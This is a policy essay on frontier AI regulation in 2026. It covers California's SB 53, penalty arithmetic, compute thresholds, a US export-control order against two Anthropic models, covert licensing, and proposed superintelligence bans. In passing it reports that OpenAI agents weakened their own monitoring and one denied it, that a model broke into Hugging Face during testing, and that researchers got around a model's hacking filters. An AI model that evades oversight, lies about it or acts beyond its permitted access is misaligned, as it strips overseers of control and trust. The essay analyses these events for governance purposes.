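The fourth category leaves room for disagreement. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office of state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether any of the year's incidents were reportable. The two cases OpenAI described in October seem closer to the definition, since its agents had weakened their own monitoring and one then denied it. The company is the first to judge whether that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

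Some officials turned to the states' other powers. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Older consumer protection and negligence laws may cover conduct that a narrow new statute misses, but they too usually apply after something has gone wrong.

Later that month OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. OpenAI had already paid for such safeguards, and a legal duty would impose the cost on its rivals too. Critics can call the request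 an attempt to hold back competitors. It is also what supporters of regulation would expect from a careful company, because when a rule binds every developer, a company no longer falls behind its rivals by being cautious.

### What a $1 million penalty is worth

In Becker's model of deterrence, a company obeys a rule when the penalty multiplied by its probability exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

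If such a developer had to delay a new model by two weeks to finish its required safeguards, and the model would raise revenue by 5 per cent, the delay would cost about $38 million, since two weeks' revenue is about $770 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation would be less than that, even if the company were certain to pay it. The attorney general would have to prove 39 separate violations for the penalties to exceed the cost of the delay.

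| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for this developer | $1 million per violation | $600 million |
| Expected fine if the chance of paying is 25 per cent | $250,000 | $150 million |
| Chance needed to outweigh a $38 million gain | Impossible with one violation | About 6 per cent |

By this calculation, the European fine could deter a large developer even if the Commission seldom imposed it, but the Californian fine could not. The gap between California's fine and the cost of the delay is smaller for a company that barely qualifies under the state's law. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would take in $1 million every 17 or 18 hours, and the same delay would cost it just under $1 million. California's penalty is therefore least likely to deter the developers with the most advanced models.

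The formula leaves out consequences that may worry a company more than the fine. A court's finding that the company had broken a safety law would help anyone who later sued it for damages, and might put off business customers. Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November, would have to explain such a finding to its investors. But these consequences follow only if somebody discovers the violation, and SB 53 gives no official the right to inspect a developer's premises or test its models. The state depends on the company's own reports, whistleblowers and outsiders who read the published documents closely.

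### Laws that gather evidence

A defender of SB 53 can answer that the law was meant mainly as a source of evidence for later rules, not as a deterrent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own safety practices and disclose how well these work, while officials check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned, first set out this approach.

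On this view, people should judge the law by the information it produces, and a small fine matters less if it still makes companies disclose. Ziosi and colleagues do not consider SB 53 sufficient. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

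The history of the chemical industry supports disclosure laws. American law required plants to report their toxic emissions, and without those reports King and Lenox could not have shown that members of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, were cleaning up no faster than other companies. The law did not forbid the pollution, but it let outsiders test the industry's promises, and the industry later tightened the programme.

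SB 53's first year was less impressive by the same standard. Large developers were already voluntarily publishing most of what the law required. The year's most important evidence, about the break-in and the incidents that followed, came from OpenAI's own announcements. The law may have revealed more to officials, since developers send their summaries of internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Starting in January 2027, that office will publish yearly reports on incidents without naming companies, though a report will contain little if no incident qualified that year. The attorney general will do the same for whistleblowers' reports.

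Even so, the year's evidence did lead to plans for stronger rules. In September Newsom signed a law on certifying independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks, as State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) notes. Two months later he announced plans for mandatory standards in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main proposals:

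- The state, not the companies, would set minimum safety standards.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and use.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- It could limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

In December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would let a state agency shut down models in an emergency and would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also require developers to report incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. Lost Coast Outpost notes that some of its provisions, including the shutdown power, resemble parts of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The evidence dilemma delayed California by two years. Nobody knows whether the earlier bill would have prevented the break-in, but the state would have had a stronger law in place when it happened.

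### Companies that write their own standard

A company that must follow its own policy has a reason to make the policy easy to follow. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework defines levels of risk but does not tie binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from that policy.

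Keeping the two documents separate may be ordinary legal caution, because a company would stop announcing its ambitions if each one became a legal duty. But it also means an auditor could check Anthropic's compliance with the legal document and find little to object to. The audits in Illinois have the same limitation, because an auditor can compare a company's conduct only with the standard that applies to it.

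Gallagher proposes a model from accounting. In the United States, a private body of experts, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules that auditors apply, rather than the companies being audited, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, has defended SB 53's flexibility, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. That concern applies much less to a standards board, which could revise its rules every few months, than to standards written into a statute.

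The more basic complaint is that disclosure does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Under SB 53, a developer can publish an assessment showing that its model is dangerous and then release it, as long as the developer's own framework allows this. No California official can forbid the release. OpenAI's framework was strict enough to hold back work on Astra in August, but a company with a weaker framework could have gone ahead. Disclosure restrains a company only if someone who reads the information can act on it, such as a customer, an insurer or a legislature. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but it has less power over a model that a developer uses only internally and never sells in Europe.

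### Models that fall below the threshold

All these laws use a compute threshold to decide which models they cover. A developer can estimate a model's computing power before training starts but can't measure its abilities until it exists. A threshold is also simple, and it exempts thousands of small, harmless models. When the Biden administration first chose 10²⁶ operations in 2023, no model on the market had used that many. The Center for Data Innovation names xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to exceed that number. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts counted only a few such models but expected the other large developers to follow soon.

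On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan wrote in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high.

If Anthropic counts operations as SB 53 does, including any later fine-tuning, most of its models from 2026 are not "frontier models" under the law. The consequences vary from one duty to another:

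| Duty under SB 53 | Does it cover a Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations? |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | No, although Anthropic must still have one if it has trained, or started to train, any larger model |
| Report on each new model | No |
| Incident reports | No |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, because this part of the law covers smaller models too, provided the employer has trained or started a larger one |

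Anthropic has continued to publish long safety reports on its main models, so the gap has not yet deprived the public of information. But the reports for those models would again be voluntary, which is the situation the law was supposed to end. The loophole would be more worrying if a developer chose not to publish. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that the threshold did not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although American government tests found them much easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

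Europe's lower threshold covers more of these models, but it too will stop covering models this capable if developers keep reducing the computation needed to train them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, falling below the European threshold after about 15 months.

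Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one. This method, called distillation, gives the small model much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original law covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

The threshold can also cover too many models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that is usually wary of regulation, cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those would be well behind the frontier by then. Kaplan's statement is a reason to doubt such counts, which rely partly on outsiders' estimates. It also points to an enforcement problem, because officials cannot determine whether the law applies to a company without knowing how much computing power it used.

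Lawmakers expected to have to revise the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The state legislature would have to pass any change, whereas the European Commission can amend its thresholds without a new law. The Center for Data Innovation wants a federal body to define frontier models by their capabilities instead. That definition would match the danger more closely, but a developer might not know until after training that it had needed safeguards during training. A law could avoid this problem by applying to any company that spends enough on developing general-purpose AI, whatever the size of each model. Anthropic would then still have to report what a model did even if it trained the model with a tenth of the computing power.

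## Government orders, licences and proposed bans in the United States

California can fine developers who ignore their own safety frameworks, but no state official can keep a model off the market. The federal government did so on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both from all its customers. The models returned on 1 July. Members of Congress have since proposed prison terms for people who develop superintelligence.

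### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They are the same underlying system with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong filters against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

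The order required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

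Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department gives this notice in private "is-informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department had often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China.

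Using such a letter against an AI model was new. As Mayer Brown points out, the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power.

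One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who thought the legal case for the order was at least plausible on its face. The courts may never rule on it, because the department lifted the controls within three weeks.

### How the models came back

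On 26 June the department let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reported that government scientists had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

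Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a common industry standard. It presented these as its own commitments, so it is unclear how much the government had demanded.

The withdrawal probably did not make anybody safer. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that many could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If those tests were sound, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable was taken off the market. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it.

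Officials also had a broader worry that military intelligence services in China or Russia might misuse advanced models, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives that concern a factual basis, given these models' reported capabilities. But the concern would have applied equally on 9 June, when Anthropic released the models.

Anthropic argued that no known safeguard stops every attempt to get around it, so recalling a model over each narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that Congress had written into law, but that this order had followed no such process.

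### A sale stopped, but not the work behind it

The June order restricted who could use two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones, and the company's American staff could keep using both. Foreign employees needed a licence to use Mythos 5 until 26 June and Fable 5 until 30 June, which may have slowed some projects. But that autumn METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in earlier years, so any delay was probably small.

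The weakness of controlling only sales became clear within weeks. OpenAI had also shown the government its new GPT-5.6 models before release, and officials approved a broad launch on 8 July. That same month, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, for which the company needed nobody's permission.

The order shows how quickly a government can act when it knows whom to address. Anthropic obeyed the same day, and everybody could see that it had. A government could order a company to stop a training run just as quickly, but outsiders would find it much harder to check whether the company had obeyed.

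### Is "voluntary" review a licence?

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It promised a "voluntary framework" for companies to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release, and set up a clearinghouse for sharing information about software flaws. The order stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. A second article in Just Security observes that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system this way anyway, because the order invoked no existing statute that would allow one.

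Then, on 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". The wider launch came after the government's approval on 8 July, a delay of about two weeks.

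Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. Conner (2026) added in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

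People with very different politics agree with him. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the technology industry, had called the programme an involuntary approval system from the start. That description is fair for releases, because a single government order against another company was enough to make OpenAI wait for permission in practice.

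Under a normal licensing law, applicants can read the rules for getting permission. The White House reportedly completed its framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the non-profit group Protect Democracy went to court to obtain the text. The government reached an agreement with the group in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce the key documents.

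Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One of the records is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. A government may have good reason to hide which hacking abilities worry it most, but it is harder to see why it should hide what law authorises the rules or which companies they cover.

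Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June order the worst form of licensing because it came after the release and followed no agreed test of what is too dangerous. Later reviews could avoid both faults. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the executive order calls for a government benchmark for measuring when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. A licensing law would need such a benchmark.

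### What Congress has considered

In September 2026 senators and representatives put forward several competing plans.

| Proposal | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by a bipartisan group of senators | Oblige developers to take reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws | Talks had stalled by 29 September |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy, Republican) | Require a "kill switch" for AI | Another senator's objection blocked it in mid-September |
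| Safety bill (Warner, Democrat) | Make safety reviews of advanced models mandatory | A Republican objection blocked it on 29 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, independent, and Casar, Democrat) | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI and create a new federal department | Introduced on 23 September, no vote |

The bipartisan draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) came closest to an ordinary licensing law. It had a serious drawback, since it would have replaced the state laws that now require developers to report incidents. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the November election.

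The blocking of the two bills is only limited evidence of opinion in the Senate. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) explains that Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) reports that Warner intends to try again. On the day of Warner's attempt, Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

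The Sanders–Casar bill is the most drastic. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

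None of these bills had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Casar has said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, will be a priority. Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote, so Sanders and Casar have a better chance of a hearing than they had in September. But Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A moderate review law is therefore more likely to pass before 2029 than a ban.

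### Defining what is forbidden

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways in their proposed criminal ban. One definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

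The first definition may cover products already on sale. Today's best models do as well as skilled people in many fields and badly in others, so a court would have to decide how many fields make a "broad range". Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise existing AI. Replacing "match or exceed" with "greatly exceed in nearly all tasks" would spare current models, but prosecutors could not act until a system was extremely powerful.

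The second definition is closer to the danger people fear, but nobody can test for it directly, because examiners cannot let a system try to overthrow a government. They would have to test for related abilities instead, such as breaking into well-defended networks or avoiding being shut down, which are much easier to measure. The bill mentions both abilities and would have the new department supervise their removal. The UK AI Security Institute has already tested models on simulated company networks, and OpenAI's framework defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability that the company acted on in August.

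A ban on AI that improves AI raises a similar difficulty, because programmers at every large developer use AI to write code and a literal ban would stop ordinary work. A law could instead limit how much AI may speed up research, using a figure such as the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. But METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was so uncertain that a prosecutor could hardly have used it to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company had exceeded such a limit. It would be easier to forbid a particular act, such as letting AI agents start large training runs that no employee has approved, because a company's computers can record who started each run.

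Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, favour this general approach. They argue that the law can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. With rules about the process, lawmakers don't have to define superintelligence in advance. However, a company might follow every step and still build something dangerous by a method the rules did not anticipate.

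Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are researchers who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that nobody should be allowed to have more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They regard this as a narrow ban because people could keep the AI products they already use.

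The limit Yudkowsky and Soares propose is clear, and inspectors can apply it before anyone has trained a dangerous model. But eight of the chips it covers fit in a single server, and many universities and ordinary businesses own more than one server. The ban would therefore take little away from the public but subject a very wide range of organisations to monitoring. A higher limit would affect fewer people but leave less margin for methods that need less computing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the burden because they think one mistake would be fatal. Someone who puts the danger at 1 per cent would probably choose a limit that covers only large data centres.

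### Finding and punishing a breach

Brookings objected to a moratorium on the grounds that only a whistleblower was likely to expose a breach. This objection is sound if the ban has no inspectors. The Sanders–Casar bill would address part of it, because the new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including before release. Its inspectors would have more trouble with hidden data centres. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is equivalent to more than 80,000 servers with eight H100 chips each.

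The bill's penalties look severe enough to deter any company, but this depends on what the company expects to gain. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion considers building a forbidden model in secret and will lose everything if the government finds out. If the chance of discovery is p and the model would add a value of G trillion dollars, the developer does better to obey when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × G

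| Value the model would add | Chance of discovery needed to deter the company |
|---|---|
| $200 billion | 17% |
| $1 trillion | 50% |
| $10 trillion | 91% |

Even closing the company is a weak threat if its owners think superintelligence would make them ten times as rich. Prison may frighten executives more, since no amount of money makes up for losing 20 years. But either punishment would come too late if the model caused a catastrophe. The bill's pause and inspections would therefore do more to prevent disaster than its penalties.

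Employees could make it more likely that a company breaking a ban is discovered. Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer. Staff who publicly support a ban might well report a company that broke it.

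### Other countries might go ahead

The most common objection to an American ban is that China would continue developing AI. RANE, a political risk firm, warned that even June's milder restrictions could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals an advantage. Trump made a similar argument in September when he refused to slow AI development because the United States was ahead.

The government's framework does nothing about foreign models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open-weight models, and the most advanced of these come from Chinese companies. Customers who lost Fable in June could have turned to Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that found the same software flaws in Anthropic's tests.

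Whether China would race to build superintelligence is a different matter, and it depends on how dangerous its leaders think superintelligence is. Suppose each of two countries values a safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at −1, while a disaster costs both of them 100. If neither builds superintelligence, each gets 0. Suppose also that whoever builds it has a 5 per cent chance of causing the disaster, and that two countries in a race are equally likely to win. The average results for country A are these:

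| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0 | −5.95 |
| A races | −4.05 | −5 |

A does best to stop if B stops, but does slightly better by racing if B races. Both countries would therefore keep an agreement to stop as long as each could see that the other was keeping it. This is more hopeful than the earlier game between two companies, in which each did better by hurrying whatever its rival did. But if both governments put the chance of disaster below about 1 per cent, racing is again the better choice whatever the other does, and an agreement would need penalties.

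In the table, a second racer also adds no danger. If A's entry made everybody hurry and raised the chance of disaster from 5 per cent to more than about 6 per cent, A would do better to stay out even if B raced. The case for a unilateral American ban depends on something like this being true, but opponents can reject it just by believing that a Chinese victory would be much worse than it is in the table.

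In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers. The agreement does not limit what either country builds and, like the biological weapons treaty, provides no inspectors. It could still be useful, because governments that learn about each other's accidents may decide the risk is higher than they had assumed. That would move them from the case in which racing is always the better choice towards the one in which both would prefer to stop. However, each government also has a reason to hide its worst accidents from a military rival.

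The Sanders–Casar bill would make a worldwide ban the aim of American foreign policy and use export controls to pursue it. One way to do this is to sell advanced chips only to companies and countries that accept oversight of how they use them. Joining would then give foreign governments access to chips, which ordinary export controls only restrict. The offer would appeal to countries that cannot make their own chips, but less to China, whose government spent much of 2026 keeping American chips out to protect its own industry. The United States would also have to accept similar inspections at home, or other countries would see the scheme as a way to preserve America's lead.

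### The risk of abuse

A government that can stop a model can also use that power against companies it dislikes. Just Security notes that the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some people suspected that the June order was further punishment. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the Commerce Department had made the decision without an interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

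Nobody has shown that the order was a punishment. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of Trump, concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It is concerned that the public can't tell whether such orders are legitimate when the system is secret. Officials could, for example, let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but refuse the Democrats, or approve one company's model and hold back its competitor's.

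A flat ban leaves less room for this kind of favouritism than case-by-case approval, because officials have fewer favours to grant. But if the ban is so vague that it arguably covers every leading model, prosecutors can choose which developer to charge, and a department that can order a company to destroy its main product has great influence over everything else the company does. A precise definition is therefore as important for preventing abuse as for making the ban work.

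The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, provided that the government discloses the restriction, the company can challenge it in court, and Congress can overrule it. Some secrecy would still be necessary, since publishing the details of a hacking technique helps hackers, but a judge can read classified evidence in private. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical limits at which a model becomes subject to controls, so that every developer would know before release whether it needed a licence. This would not require a new law.
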